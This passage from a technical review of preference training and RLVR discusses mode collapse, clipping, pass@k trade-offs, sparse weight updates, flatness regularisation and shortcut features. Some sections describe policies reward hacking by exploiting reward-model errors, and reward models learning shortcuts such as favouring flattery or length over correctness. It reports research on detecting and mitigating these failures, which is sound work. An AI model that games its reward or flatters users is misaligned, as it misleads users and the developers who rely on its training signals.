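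A correctness reward creates the same problem in RLVR. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen et al., 2026) shows that weak regularisation or equal rewards can make the optimum itself concentrated. If one correct answer starts out 1,000 times as likely as another, the optimum keeps that ratio, as the nearest solution does, so almost every correct sample gives the same answer. The paper proposes rescaling the rewards so that the optimum covers all the high-reward regions.

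### Answers that sampling misses

Policy-gradient training estimates the value of an answer only from the responses it samples. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) analyses an update in which a token's estimated advantage is zero unless a sampled response contains it. Suppose a correct answer, A, has a probability of 0.3 and another correct answer, B, has a probability of 0.01. A group of 16 samples misses B 85% of the time. If such a group contains both A and wrong answers, the update raises A's probability, and the softmax lowers B's even though B is correct.

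Without clipping, B's absence from most groups doesn't change the average update, because the occasional group that contains B gives it a large boost. A single run can still drift. For example, a developer might repeatedly draw 16 correct responses and refit the policy to the proportions in that sample. If A and B start at 75% and 25%, their expected shares never change, but every run eventually ends with only one of them, A in 75% of runs and B in 25%. The expected probability that two samples differ falls by a sixteenth each round, so it halves in about 11 rounds. Small learning rates slow this drift, and shared weights can alter it. A response that never appears in the samples can gain probability only if updates to other responses raise it.

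Plain policy gradients also systematically favour frequent answers, as the three-answer calculation showed. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes dividing each answer's reward by its current probability. If the gradient treats the divisor as a constant, the update maximises the sum of r(y) log π(y), which is highest when probability is proportional to reward. Rewards of 0.9, 1.0 and 0 then lead to probabilities of 0.47, 0.53 and 0, whereas unpenalised training puts all the probability on one answer.

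The starting model's tendencies can also lead training to the wrong method. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (Barzilai, Wolf and Basri, 2026) studies a simplified model of RLVR in which each step of a solution is a choice among fixed skills. Training reinforces a step if the model is more likely to reach a correct final answer when it chooses that step than when it doesn't. Suppose the correct first step leads to success only 5% of the time, because the model usually makes a mistake later, while a shortcut succeeds 20% of the time. Training then suppresses the correct step, even though it would be the better choice if the model handled the later steps well.

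### How clipping changes entropy

PPO and GRPO can take several gradient steps on one batch of responses. To limit how far the policy moves from the version that generated the batch, they clip the ratio of each token's new probability to its old one, commonly at 0.8 and 1.2. With these limits, the gradient for a token vanishes once the ratio rises above 1.2 in an above-average response or falls below 0.8 in a below-average one. The clip is part of the training loss, but it affects entropy only as a side effect.

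Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) use random rewards to isolate clipping's side effect on entropy in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*. Without clipping, the upward and downward pushes from these rewards cancel on average, so to a first approximation entropy doesn't change.

Their explanation relies on a language model usually giving one token most of the probability. A probability above 0.83 can't rise by 20%, so when one token is that likely, the upper clip affects only unlikely tokens. It blocks further upward pushes on an unlikely token whose probability has already risen, but not downward ones, so unlikely tokens lose probability on average and entropy falls. The lower clip blocks downward pushes on unlikely tokens whose probability has already fallen, which protects them and raises entropy.

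The measurements agree with the proofs, although the proofs assume a separate logit for every token in every context and a single small step. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the most likely token had a probability of at least 0.7 at 88% of positions before training and at 97% after 360 steps. In a test with the AdamW optimiser, Park and colleagues copied a partly trained Qwen2.5-3B and changed only the clipping in the next update. The upper clip lowered entropy by 0.0016 and the lower clip raised it by 0.0005. With random rewards and equal clipping on both sides, the upper clip had the larger effect and entropy fell. In a randomly initialised network, whose predictions are nearly uniform, entropy stayed roughly constant.

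Rewarding correctness lowers entropy by itself, because training suppresses wrong answers, but clipping still affects the outcome. Park and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with RLVR and averaged the results over four mathematics benchmarks.

| Clipping | Average accuracy of one attempt | Problems solved in at least one of 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides | 38.0% | 53.5% |
| Lower only | 38.2% | 58.5% |
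| Upper only | 35.6% | 50.2% |

Removing the upper clip let the model solve a wider range of problems but did not change its average accuracy. The size of the benefit is uncertain because there were only three runs per setting, with standard deviations of one to five points. The mechanism requires only positive and negative advantages, so it should also operate in PPO with a learned reward, but these experiments did not use human preferences.

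### Why random rewards can help

Clipping became prominent in this debate because of a surprising RLVR result. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards. Its accuracy on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. They attributed the gain to the upper clip, which lets a token with a probability of 0.5 gain up to 0.1 before the gradient vanishes, but a token at 0.01 only 0.002. In their account, this difference amplified a useful behaviour from pre-training, reasoning in code.

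*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) disputes this account and attributes the gain to contamination, meaning the model had seen the test problems in pre-training. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of them, while Llama-3.1-8B could complete only 3.8%. On newly generated arithmetic problems, correct rewards worked, but random rewards gave at most small, unstable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also found no discernible improvement on LiveMathBench, where the model showed no sign of memorisation.

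Contamination may not be the whole explanation either. Chen and colleagues report gains in the Llama and QwQ model families, and calculate that the clipping bias is too small to provide a useful learning signal. They agree with Park and colleagues that clipping lowers entropy, but find that lower entropy alone doesn't improve performance. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that spurious rewards helped Llama on two kinds of logic puzzle, even though it almost never reasoned in code on those puzzles.

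Some of the improvement may not require training. In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up by Shao and colleagues, a meaningless prompt alone improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 result by 19.4% over the default prompt. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) gives a broader explanation, in which random updates help when the starting model can already produce the right behaviour and the prompt contains enough information to elicit it.

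The same concentration can help one model and harm another, depending on whether the model's favourite method is its more accurate one. If a model uses its favourite method 70% of the time, with a success rate of 60%, and another method the rest of the time, with a success rate of 30%, its accuracy is 51%. Always using the favourite raises accuracy to 60%. If the success rates are swapped, always using the favourite lowers accuracy from 39% to 30%. This is consistent with Park and colleagues' finding that random rewards reduced entropy in Qwen, Llama and OLMo models, and with Shao and colleagues' earlier finding of clear benefits mainly in Qwen.

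The cause of the original gain is still unsettled. The review *Checking the Checkers* (October 2026) notes that the studies differ in their prompts, clipping and models. The evidence that random rewards can concentrate a policy is stronger than the evidence for any one explanation of the higher scores.

### One attempt or many

RLVR often raises pass@1, the probability of solving a problem in one attempt, but the starting model matches or overtakes the tuned model on pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Liu (2026) argues in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* that this trade-off is unavoidable.

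In Liu's model, a policy divides its probability among a fixed set of strategies that all prompts share. Training shifts probability towards the strategies with the highest average success. The central assumption, exclusive specialisation, is that each strategy is the only way to solve some of the prompts. Because the probabilities add up to one, any change must take probability from at least one strategy, and the prompts that only this strategy solves become harder.

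Suppose 80% of prompts require strategy 1, the other 20% require strategy 2, and the right strategy always works. The starting model uses the strategies 60% and 40% of the time, and training changes these rates to 90% and 10%.

| Attempts (k) | Starting model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 74% |
| 2 | 80% | 83% |
| 4 | 95% | 87% |
| 8 | 99.6% | 91% |
| 32 | above 99.9% | 99.3% |

The tuned model is better with one or two attempts and worse with more. It hasn't lost strategy 2, and with enough attempts it would still solve nearly every prompt.

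The theorem requires exclusive specialisation. Liu gives a counterexample with three strategies, each the best on one prompt, where the third is also nearly as good as the other two on their prompts. Moving probability to this generalist raises average success without making any prompt harder. Even with exclusive specialisation, the theorem guarantees only that some prompt becomes harder. To show that the starting model overtakes the tuned model at large k, Liu must also assume that only strategies with below-average success can solve the hardest prompts. The paper's subtitle, "Every pass@1 Gain Has a pass@k Price", is therefore broader than the theorem.

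The model also fixes the success rate of each strategy on each prompt, so training can only redistribute probability among strategies. A real update might improve a strategy or create a new one. The conclusion that RLVR cannot extend a model's reasoning follows partly from assuming that neither can happen.

Liu checks the prediction against published results for Qwen2.5-7B trained with GRPO. On Omni-MATH, a mathematics benchmark, the trained model led the starting model by 14.9 points with one attempt and 3.0 with 64, but trailed it by 0.8 with 256. On MATH-500, the starting model did not overtake the trained one within 256 attempts. The shrinking lead fits the theory, but a 0.8-point deficit on one benchmark is weak evidence that the starting model overtakes the trained one given enough attempts. Liu calls the comparison indicative.

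Other RLVR experiments show that the exchange rate isn't fixed. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control* that making likely responses more probable reduces entropy, and making them less probable increases it. GRPO's advantages average to zero, but entropy still tends to fall because the model is more confident in its above-average responses. Their method, Entrocraft, discards above-average responses when entropy is too low and below-average ones when it is too high. It raised pass@32 on the AIME 2025 competition problems by 50% relative to the baseline, and the model kept improving for up to four times as long during training.

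This result and Park and colleagues' test without the upper clip both contradict a fixed trade-off between accuracy and entropy. They don't contradict Liu's theorem, because they compare one RLVR run with another, while the theorem compares a tuned model with its starting model. Liu allows for gains of one run over another when ordinary training is inefficient, and cites a diversity bonus that improved GRPO at every measured k. ProRL, a 2025 study of prolonged training that Liu also cites, challenges the theorem more strongly, arguing that the tuned model can stay ahead of its starting model.

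Pass@k has no direct equivalent for preference-trained models, because most prompts have no automatic test of success. The closest practical counterpart is to sample several responses and have a user or reward model select one, which is less useful if the responses are all alike. Robert Kirk and coauthors found less diverse output after RLHF than after SFT, but that doesn't establish the kind of trade-off Liu describes.

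### What a KL measurement misses

A policy that concentrates on the reference model's favourite answers is simple in the sense that a few answers describe most of what it does. This concentration doesn't require a small weight change, and very different changes in the policy can have the same KL divergence. Suppose the reference model gives one answer a probability of 50% and each of 50 others 1%. A tuned policy that always gives the favourite has the same KL divergence from the reference model as one that never gives it and chooses equally among the rest.

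| Policy | Reverse KL from the reference | Effective number of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0 | 14 |
| Only the favourite | 0.69 | 1 |
| Everything except the favourite | 0.69 | 50 |

One change removes all diversity and the other more than triples it, as measured by the effective number of answers (the exponential of the entropy). Both changes have the same reverse KL. Their forward KL is also the same. It is infinite, or 1.61 if each policy leaves 1% of its probability for the answers it would otherwise drop.

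The entropy of individual tokens can also be misleading. In one of Liu's simulations, the entropy over strategies fell from 2.77 to 2.14 while the entropy over tokens rose from 6.85 to 7.27, because the remaining strategies allowed more varied wording. Detecting a loss of diversity therefore requires sampling many responses to the same prompt and grouping them by method or opinion, not just by wording.

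## What changes in the weights

After preference training, most of a model's stored weights often have exactly the values they had before. Later experiments suggest that this is mostly because of how computers store numbers, rather than because training favours simple solutions, meaning ones that change few weights. However, the pattern of changes does depend on the pretrained model.

### Sparse updates

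In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared released models before and after reinforcement learning. They count DPO and other offline preference methods as reinforcement learning. In their main results, this training left between 68.5% and 96% of the weights unchanged, while SFT left only 6% to 15% unchanged. None of the models was trained with a penalty that favours sparse updates.

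They treated two values as equal if the difference was at most 0.00001. Many weights in a language model are very small, so this tolerance can hide real changes. The table compares it with a tolerance a thousand times smaller.

| Method and model | Unchanged, tolerance 0.00001 | Unchanged, tolerance 0.00000001 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, Tulu 3 8B | 81.4% | 76.0% |
| DPO, Tulu 3 70B | 95.2% | 87.6% |
| KTO, Eurus 7B | 96.0% | 71.8% |
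| ORPO, Mistral 7B (alpha version) | 53.2% | 50.4% |
| PPO, Mistral 7B | 80.8% | 52.5% |
| GRPO, DeepSeekMath 7B | 68.5% | 68.1% |

KTO and ORPO are offline preference methods, while the PPO and GRPO models were trained on mathematics. With the stricter tolerance, the share of changed weights in the KTO model rises from 4% to 28%. Updates are still much sparser than after SFT, but the most striking figures depend on the tolerance.

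The changed weights were spread fairly evenly over the layers, except that the normalisation layers hardly changed. The updates were also nearly full rank. On average, their rank (the number of independent directions in a matrix) was more than 99% of the maximum. A matrix can be both sparse and full rank. For example, a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix whose only non-zero entries are those on its diagonal has full rank, although 99.98% of its entries are zero.

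Mukherjee and colleagues then repeated the DPO and PRIME training from the same starting models, but froze every weight that had not changed in the first run. PRIME is an on-policy method, which they applied to mathematics problems. In the new DPO model, 94% of the weights had the same values as in the fully trained one, and in the new PRIME model, 90.5% did. The new models had slightly higher average benchmark scores than the fully trained ones, with 41.9 compared with 40.3 for DPO and 72.2 compared with 69.8 for PRIME.

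The experiment shows that the frozen weights didn't need to move. The agreement between the weights is less impressive, because frozen weights match automatically. If 80% of the weights are frozen, an overall agreement of 90% means that only half of the rest match. All the weights matched at a tolerance of 0.0001, but that is loose enough that the tuned model might match its starting model almost as well. The method also requires a full training run to find the subnetwork.

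An explicit KL penalty made little difference to how sparse the updates were. GRPO left 69.8% of the weights unchanged with the penalty and 68.8% without it. The source of the responses seemed to matter much more. SFT on a model's own correct answers left 91% unchanged, whereas DPO without prior SFT on similar data left less than 8% unchanged. Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that updates are sparse when the training responses are close to what the model already produces.

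### How rounding erases an update

Developers commonly train language models in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with seven binary digits after the leading 1. The gap between neighbouring values grows with their size. For values between 1/64 and 1/32, the gap is 1/8,192, or about 0.000122.

Suppose a weight is 0.020020. The next value that bfloat16 can store is 0.020142. Adding 0.00005 gives 0.020070, which rounds back to 0.020020, so the update has no effect. Adding 0.00007 gives 0.020090, which rounds up to 0.020142. For a weight near 0.0002, neighbouring values are only about 0.000001 apart, so an update of 0.00005 would change the weight.

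The effect over many steps depends on when the software rounds. A thousand steps of 0.0000005 each, a typical size in preference training, add up to 0.0005. If the software rounds to bfloat16 after every step, the weight stays at 0.020020 because each step is too small to change the rounded value. If it keeps a running total in the more precise float32 format and rounds only at the end, the weight reaches 0.020508.

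Shenfeld and colleagues tested this explanation in their runs with task-success rewards. When they repeated the training in float32, the models performed identically but their updates were no longer sparse at all. Most weights had received updates too small for bfloat16 to record.

Rounding could also explain why SFT looks so different. SFT updates are often larger, partly because developers usually choose a higher learning rate, so fewer are lost to rounding. Comparisons of released models don't control for the learning rate.

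### Where the updates land

Rounding explains why small changes disappear, but not why separate runs tend to change the same weights. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, studied this mainly in RLVR. They replaced the fixed tolerance with a test that amounts to exact equality in bfloat16. By this test, RLVR left 36% to 92% of the weights unchanged and SFT left 0.6% to 18.8%. Raising the learning rate removed most of the sparsity, as the rounding account predicts.

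Five RLVR runs started from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model but used different data and algorithms. In pairwise comparisons of one of the attention matrices, both runs had changed 58% of the weights that either had changed, compared with 43% expected by chance. The changes formed stripes along particular rows and columns.

Zhu and colleagues explain these patterns in three parts.

1. Each on-policy update changes the policy by only a small KL divergence, even without an explicit penalty.
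2. The structure of the pretrained weights steers this small change away from the directions that matter most to the model's output.
3. Rounding to bfloat16 hides the smallest changes, which makes the update look sparse.

Sensitivity links the first two parts. For a short step of length d in a given direction, the KL divergence is roughly ½ad², where a measures how sensitive the output is to movement in that direction. A limit on KL divergence therefore allows larger steps in less sensitive directions. For example, a limit of 0.0002 allows a step of 0.01 in a direction with a = 4, but a step of 0.1 in a direction with a = 0.04. The limit doesn't make training move in the less sensitive directions, and gradients are often largest in the sensitive ones, so the claim that training is steered towards insensitive directions needs separate evidence.

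Measuring sensitivity directly takes too much compute in a large model, so Zhu and colleagues use principal directions as a proxy. A weight matrix is a sum of rank-one matrices, and its principal directions are the directions of the largest ones. RLVR rotated the principal directions much less than SFT did and hardly changed the sizes of the rank-one matrices. The same was true of two models trained on preferences, one with DPO and one with SimPO, so the finding isn't limited to RLVR.

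To test whether the pretrained structure causes the pattern, researchers rotated the weights inside selected layers of Qwen3-4B-Base without changing what the model computes. In one layer they also reordered the attention heads. After training, the overlap with an ordinary run fell to chance level in the altered layers and stayed high in the others.

This is good evidence that the positions of the updates depend on how the pretrained weights are arranged. It is weaker evidence for steering by sensitivity, because a rotation also changes which individual weights are large, and so which updates survive rounding. The same problem affects the finding that RLVR avoids "principal weights", since these tend to be large. Repeating both comparisons in float32 would separate the two explanations.

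Their freezing experiment is more convincing. Training only the half of the weights most closely tied to the principal directions gave the slowest progress of any subset they tried. Training only the other half plus the small weights from the first half, about 70% of the total, followed the full run closely and reached similar accuracy.

### How much capacity training needs

Low-rank adapters directly limit the rank of an update. The best-known method, LoRA, freezes each original matrix and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, a rank-one addition has 8,192 adjustable numbers instead of 16.8 million.

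Zhu and colleagues cite a 2025 report by John Schulman and coauthors in which even rank-one adapters could match full reinforcement learning. Ordinary updates have nearly full rank, but they may still consist of a few important directions and thousands of negligible ones, because rank counts every direction equally, however little it contributes. Rounding can also raise the rank. For example, a 2 × 2 update with 0.00005 in every position has rank one, but if rounding erases one entry, the rank becomes two.

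A rough count of information suggests why a small adapter could be enough for preferences too. A label marking the better of two responses carries at most one bit, so the labels on 60,000 pairs carry at most 60,000 bits. A single rank-one adapter of the size above, stored in 16-bit numbers, can store about 131,000 bits. The count is not a strict limit because it leaves out the text of the responses, from which DPO also learns.

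Zhu and colleagues compared LoRA with PiSSA, a variant that starts its adapter from the principal directions. PiSSA gave no clear advantage on mathematics problems across three ranks and three learning rates, and it often collapsed early at high learning rates. These runs lasted only 200 steps and used verifiable rewards, so they are indirect evidence about preference training.

A low-capacity update can still change behaviour a lot. For example, a rank-one change to the output layer can raise the logit of a single token whenever the model starts an answer. If the coefficient is large enough, every answer begins with that token.

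### Flat regions and accurate rewards

An update can also be simple in the sense that it ends in a flat region. If the weights move a short distance ρ, the objective changes by at most about ρ times the gradient norm (the length of the gradient vector), plus a curvature term that scales with ρ². A small gradient norm therefore means the objective is nearly flat close by.

The gradient norm during training is also a rough indicator of the curvature. If the loss is ½ad² at a distance d from the optimum, its gradient is ad. At d = 0.1, the gradient is 10 in a sharp valley with a = 100 and 0.1 in a shallow one with a = 1. Random variation between batches keeps the weights from settling exactly at the optimum, where the gradient would be zero, so the norm tends to stay higher in the sharp valley.

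Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) argue in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that reward models are more accurate in flat regions. They assume that similar responses have similar true rewards, so if the reward model gives two similar responses very different scores, at least one score must be wrong. A policy at a sharp maximum is more likely to produce such pairs.

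The last step has a formula. Suppose the true rewards of two similar responses can differ by at most g, but the reward model's scores differ by more than K, where K is larger than g. If a fraction P of the sampled pairs are like this, the reward model's Bradley-Terry loss exceeds that of the true reward by at least

2(σ(K) − σ(g))² P.

With g = 0.2, K = 2 and P = 10%, the excess is at least 0.022. For comparison, guessing at random gives a loss of 0.69.

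The proof connects flatness in the weights with flatness across responses by assuming a Gaussian policy, which chooses a point in a continuous space by adding random noise to an average. A language model chooses discrete tokens, and the distance between two texts has no obvious definition. Adding "not" to a sentence barely changes the text but can reverse its meaning. Ackermann and colleagues suggest measuring distance by meaning and acknowledge that rewards for correct reasoning may still change abruptly.

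Although sharp maxima imply errors in the reward model, flat ones don't imply that it is accurate. A policy can also reach a flat region by collapsing onto a bad answer. For two responses whose rewards differ by 1, the gradient of the expected reward with respect to the gap between their logits is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the better response. This is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but about 0.001 at both p = 0.999 and p = 0.001, and in the latter case the policy almost always gives the worse response.

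### Reference resets and gradient penalties

Ackermann and colleagues first tested the idea with reference resets instead of an added gradient penalty. Resets keep the usual KL penalty but replace the reference model with the current policy at regular intervals. Barrett and Dherin showed in 2021 that gradient descent with finite steps already has a mild tendency towards small gradients. This tendency acts mainly late in training, once the reward has stopped rising. Resets allow several such phases without stopping progress.

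The closed-form optimum suggests that resets should only weaken the KL penalty. If each stage reached its optimum, five stages with β = 0.1 would end at the same policy as one stage with β = 0.02. But in a test with Pythia 1B, no fixed β matched the resets. Ackermann and colleagues attribute the difference to implicit gradient regularisation. Resets also need many more gradient steps, which may contribute.

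In one run with resets, the gradient norm rose sharply after each reset and fell once the reward had levelled off. Sharpness and the reward model's Bradley-Terry loss fell with it. This supports the proposed link, although all these quantities could change together because training was converging.

The main comparison used summaries of forum posts. A large "gold" reward model supplied the preference labels in place of people and also scored the results. The table shows how often the gold model scored a model's summary above the reference summary.

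| Method | Pythia 1B | Pythia 2.8B | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 45.9% | 68.0% | 48.5% | 71.6% |
| DPO with resets | 45.5% | 66.6% | 49.7% | 73.4% |
| GRPO with a fixed reference | 62.2% | 68.5% | 54.1% | 82.5% |
| GRPO with resets | 78.1% | 76.4% | 70.2% | 82.0% |

Resets helped GRPO in three of the four models but made little difference to DPO. Ackermann and colleagues suspect that DPO doesn't benefit because it has no separate reward model whose sharp maxima it could exploit.

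They then regularised explicitly by adding a penalty on the squared gradient norm. The method computes the gradient twice, the second time after a small step along the first gradient, and uses the difference to estimate the penalty's effect. This adds little time because both calculations use the same sampled responses, and generating them takes most of the time.

For general instructions, GPT-4.1 Nano supplied the preferences and judged the final models against reference answers.

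| Regularisation | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| Reference resets with a KL penalty | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient penalty, no KL penalty | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

The gradient penalty did best at every size, but the gains over the KL penalty were under two points in the two smaller models. In three repetitions of the whole 1.5B pipeline, the gradient penalty helped most when the reward model was weak, and resets did slightly better with the strongest reward model.

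The gains were larger when a language model judged answers to mathematics problems. With a 1.5B model as both student and judge, accuracy on GSM8K was 1.9% without regularisation, 55.5% with a KL penalty and 67.8% with a gradient penalty. The judge had access to the correct answers, so this setup is closer to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) than to learning from human preferences.

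Unlike the KL penalty, a gradient penalty doesn't keep the policy near the reference model, so a solution that is flat in this sense can still be far from it. If the theory is right, the advantage is that the policy can change a lot where the reward model is reliable.

### Sharpness-aware training

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) is another way to seek flat regions. At each step, it moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and uses that gradient to update the original weights.

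*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) uses SAM to counter the squeezing effect. In the earlier four-token example, one step that pushed the least likely token down raised the most likely one from 0.70 to 0.80. SAM first takes a step that raises the loss, which here makes the unlikely token more likely, and computes its gradient at that point, where the distribution is less peaked. If this first step changes the logits by the full gradient, which is much further than in practice, the most likely token rises only to 0.77.

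The theory covers a softmax classifier with fixed input features, so it doesn't address displacement through the hidden state. The practical version applies the ascent step only to the output layer, which adds 2% to 3% to the training time.

On the HH-RLHF dialogues, Pythia 2.8B won 60.5% of comparisons with the human-preferred responses, up from 56.4% with ordinary DPO. On summaries, its win rate rose from 34.8% to 36.6%, but making the uphill step ten times as large lowered it to 29.9%. In Mistral-7B, one measure of total curvature fell by 11%, a modest increase in flatness.

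Luo and colleagues also repeated Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment with Gemma-2B-IT. On held-out requests, the refusal rate was 72.3% before training, 70.8% after DPO and 75.4% after DPO with SAM. These percentages are consistent with a test set of 65 requests, so the last two rates would differ by three refusals. Ordinary DPO lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts by only 3.5 percentage points, far less than in the original experiment. SAM had a larger effect when combined with CHES filtering, raising the held-out refusal rate from 78.5% with filtering alone to 87.7%.

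*Flat-RLVR* (Kim, Lee and Yoon, 2026) combined SAM with GRPO to preserve less common correct solutions during RLVR. In Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the average share of problems solved in at least one of 256 attempts rose from 64.8% to 67.3% with SAM, while single-attempt accuracy went from 15.6% to 15.2%, but the confidence intervals overlap for both measures. On programming problems, the gain with 256 attempts was clearer, from 85.6% to 89.6%, but single-attempt accuracy fell from 56.7% to 54.5%.

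Kim and colleagues confirmed that SAM led to a flatter region. Random changes to the weights raised the loss by an average of 0.06 after training with SAM and 0.44 after ordinary GRPO. Their theoretical result is that SAM widens the gap between common and rare correct answers less than GRPO does. The result adds little, because it assumes that SAM's correction outweighs the remaining error terms, which by their own equations is equivalent to the conclusion. The method also centres the gradients and adjusts the uphill step to the difficulty of the prompt, so SAM may not explain the whole gain.

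### Simple weights and simple behaviour

Of these measures, low rank is the most convincing sign of a simple update, because it limits how much information the update can contain. But the developer imposes that limit by choosing an adapter, so the experiments don't show that ordinary preference training finds a low-rank solution by itself.

Sparsity is a weaker explanation for a model's simple behaviour. In Shenfeld and colleagues' runs, changing the number format removed the sparsity without affecting performance, so the number of changed weights can't be the cause. DPO's sparse gradient features don't change this conclusion, because they don't guarantee a sparse update.

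Flatness can differ between models that behave identically. Suppose a model multiplies its input by two weights in turn, so its output depends only on their product. The weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) then give the same output for every input. The gradient of the product has a norm of 1.4 in the first case and 10 in the second, so a gradient penalty would favour the first.

Where flatter training did change behaviour, the new behaviour wasn't obviously simpler. Kim and colleagues' models kept more probability on rare correct solutions than models trained with ordinary GRPO, which made their answers more varied.

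## Shortcuts: length, style and opening tokens

A tuned model can also be simple in the sense that it relies on a simple feature, like the earlier policy that learns to add a greeting. Neural networks tend to rely on the easiest feature that predicts the label, which is called simplicity bias. In preference training, that feature may be length, formatting or the first few words, and it may have little to do with the answer's quality.

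### The cost of a complex feature

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, explain this tendency through data compression. Suppose you want to send a list of preference labels to someone who already has the responses. You could send every label at a cost of one bit each. Alternatively, you could first send a rule that predicts the labels, and then only the information needed to correct its mistakes. The second method costs

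L + N × H

bits, where L is the length of the rule's description, N is the number of pairs and H is the average number of bits per label that the rule leaves unexplained. A complex rule has a large L, so it is worth sending only if it lowers H enough over N pairs. The theory treats a trained network as if it had chosen the rule with the lowest total cost.

Suppose the longer response is preferred in 70% of pairs and the better response in 90%. If a rule is right with probability p, encoding each label given the rule takes −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits, which is 0.88 for length and 0.47 for quality. Suppose also that the length rule takes 50 bits to describe and the quality rule 4,000. The quality rule takes 3,950 more bits to describe but 0.41 fewer bits per label, so it gives a shorter total description above about 9,600 pairs.

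| Pairs | No rule | Length | Quality | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 138 | 4,047 | 4,093 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 931 | 4,469 | 4,475 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 8,863 | 8,690 | 8,305 |
| 100,000 | 100,000 | 88,179 | 50,900 | 46,597 |

The last column shows a rule that combines length and quality, assuming that their errors are independent. Length alone is favoured from about 420 pairs to about 8,800, and the combined rule is favoured beyond that. More data therefore leads the model to learn quality without removing its reliance on length, because length still helps to predict the labels that would be predicted wrongly from quality alone. Marty and colleagues' own analysis compares only rules that use separate features, which they list as a limitation.

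They estimate L by training a network on larger and larger samples and summing how much worse its predictions are at each stage than the final network's. By this measure, a feature is simple if a network can learn it from few examples.

The experiments used small image classifiers, not language models, to decide whether a handwritten digit was at least 5. In one version, the digit's shape always indicated the right answer and its colour did so for 75% of images. Networks relied on colour when trained on little data and on shape when trained on more.

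In another version, shape predicted the label correctly only 85% of the time, while colour combined with a pattern along the edge of the image predicted it exactly. The pattern showed how to interpret the colour, but using it required memorising 100 patterns. Networks relied on shape with a moderate amount of data and switched to colour and pattern with a large amount, so extra data replaced a feature that would work elsewhere with one that would not. Across all the variations, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976, although the real networks switched gradually.

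This may not apply directly to preference training, because those networks started from random weights. Marty and colleagues suggest that pre-training makes complex features easier to learn. A language model that can already distinguish good answers from bad ones might need few preference pairs to start using that distinction. The example's figure of 4,000 bits could therefore be far too high for a strong model.

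The training procedure may not be the main source of the bias towards simple functions. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) cite studies of untrained networks which found that the architecture alone favours simple functions, and that ReLU, a common activation function, is an important cause. They also learned new activation functions for particular tasks. These made little difference to image classification but improved accuracy on regression and tabular data, where the better models computed more complex functions. If the same is true of language models, changing the preference loss or the optimiser might leave much of the bias in place.

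### Length and style in preference data

Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, give a testable definition of a shortcut. They divide the features of a response into those that determine its true reward and spurious ones that only correlate with the labels. A reward model has learned a shortcut if its accuracy drops sharply on new pairs where the spurious features no longer correlate with the labels. For example, a model trained on data in which the preferred responses mostly agree with the user may rank flattery above a correct answer.

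Standard reward models show such a drop. In *DynaCF*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) trained two of them on HelpSteer3, a preference dataset, and tested them on RM-Bench, which groups its pairs by difficulty. On the hard pairs, superficial features are a poor guide to quality. Their method uses fixed rules to rewrite each preferred response with plainer formatting, wording or tone while keeping its content. If the rewrite changes the reward margin a lot, the method gives the pair less weight in training.

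| Reward model | Accuracy on easy pairs | Accuracy on hard pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, standard training | 91.3% | 41.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, DynaCF | 91.1% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, standard training | 90.3% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, DynaCF | 90.4% | 54.4% |

The smaller standard model did worse than random guessing on hard pairs, so the features it relied on must often have pointed to the wrong response. DynaCF raised its accuracy only to the level of guessing.

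DPO data can contain the same kind of shortcut. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* examines a cheap way of making preference pairs, in which a larger model writes every preferred response and a smaller model from the same family writes every rejected one. The researchers started with an existing dataset in which many models wrote the responses and a language model judged them. They kept the prompts and generated new responses with fixed pairs of models.

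| Source of the pairs | Preferred response is longer | Median difference in characters |
|---|---|---|
| Many models and a judge | 55% | 64 |
| Qwen3-4B over Qwen3-0.6B | 82% | 510 |
| Gemma2-27B over Gemma2-9B | 87% | 723 |
| OLMo2-7B over OLMo2-1B | 48% | 0 |

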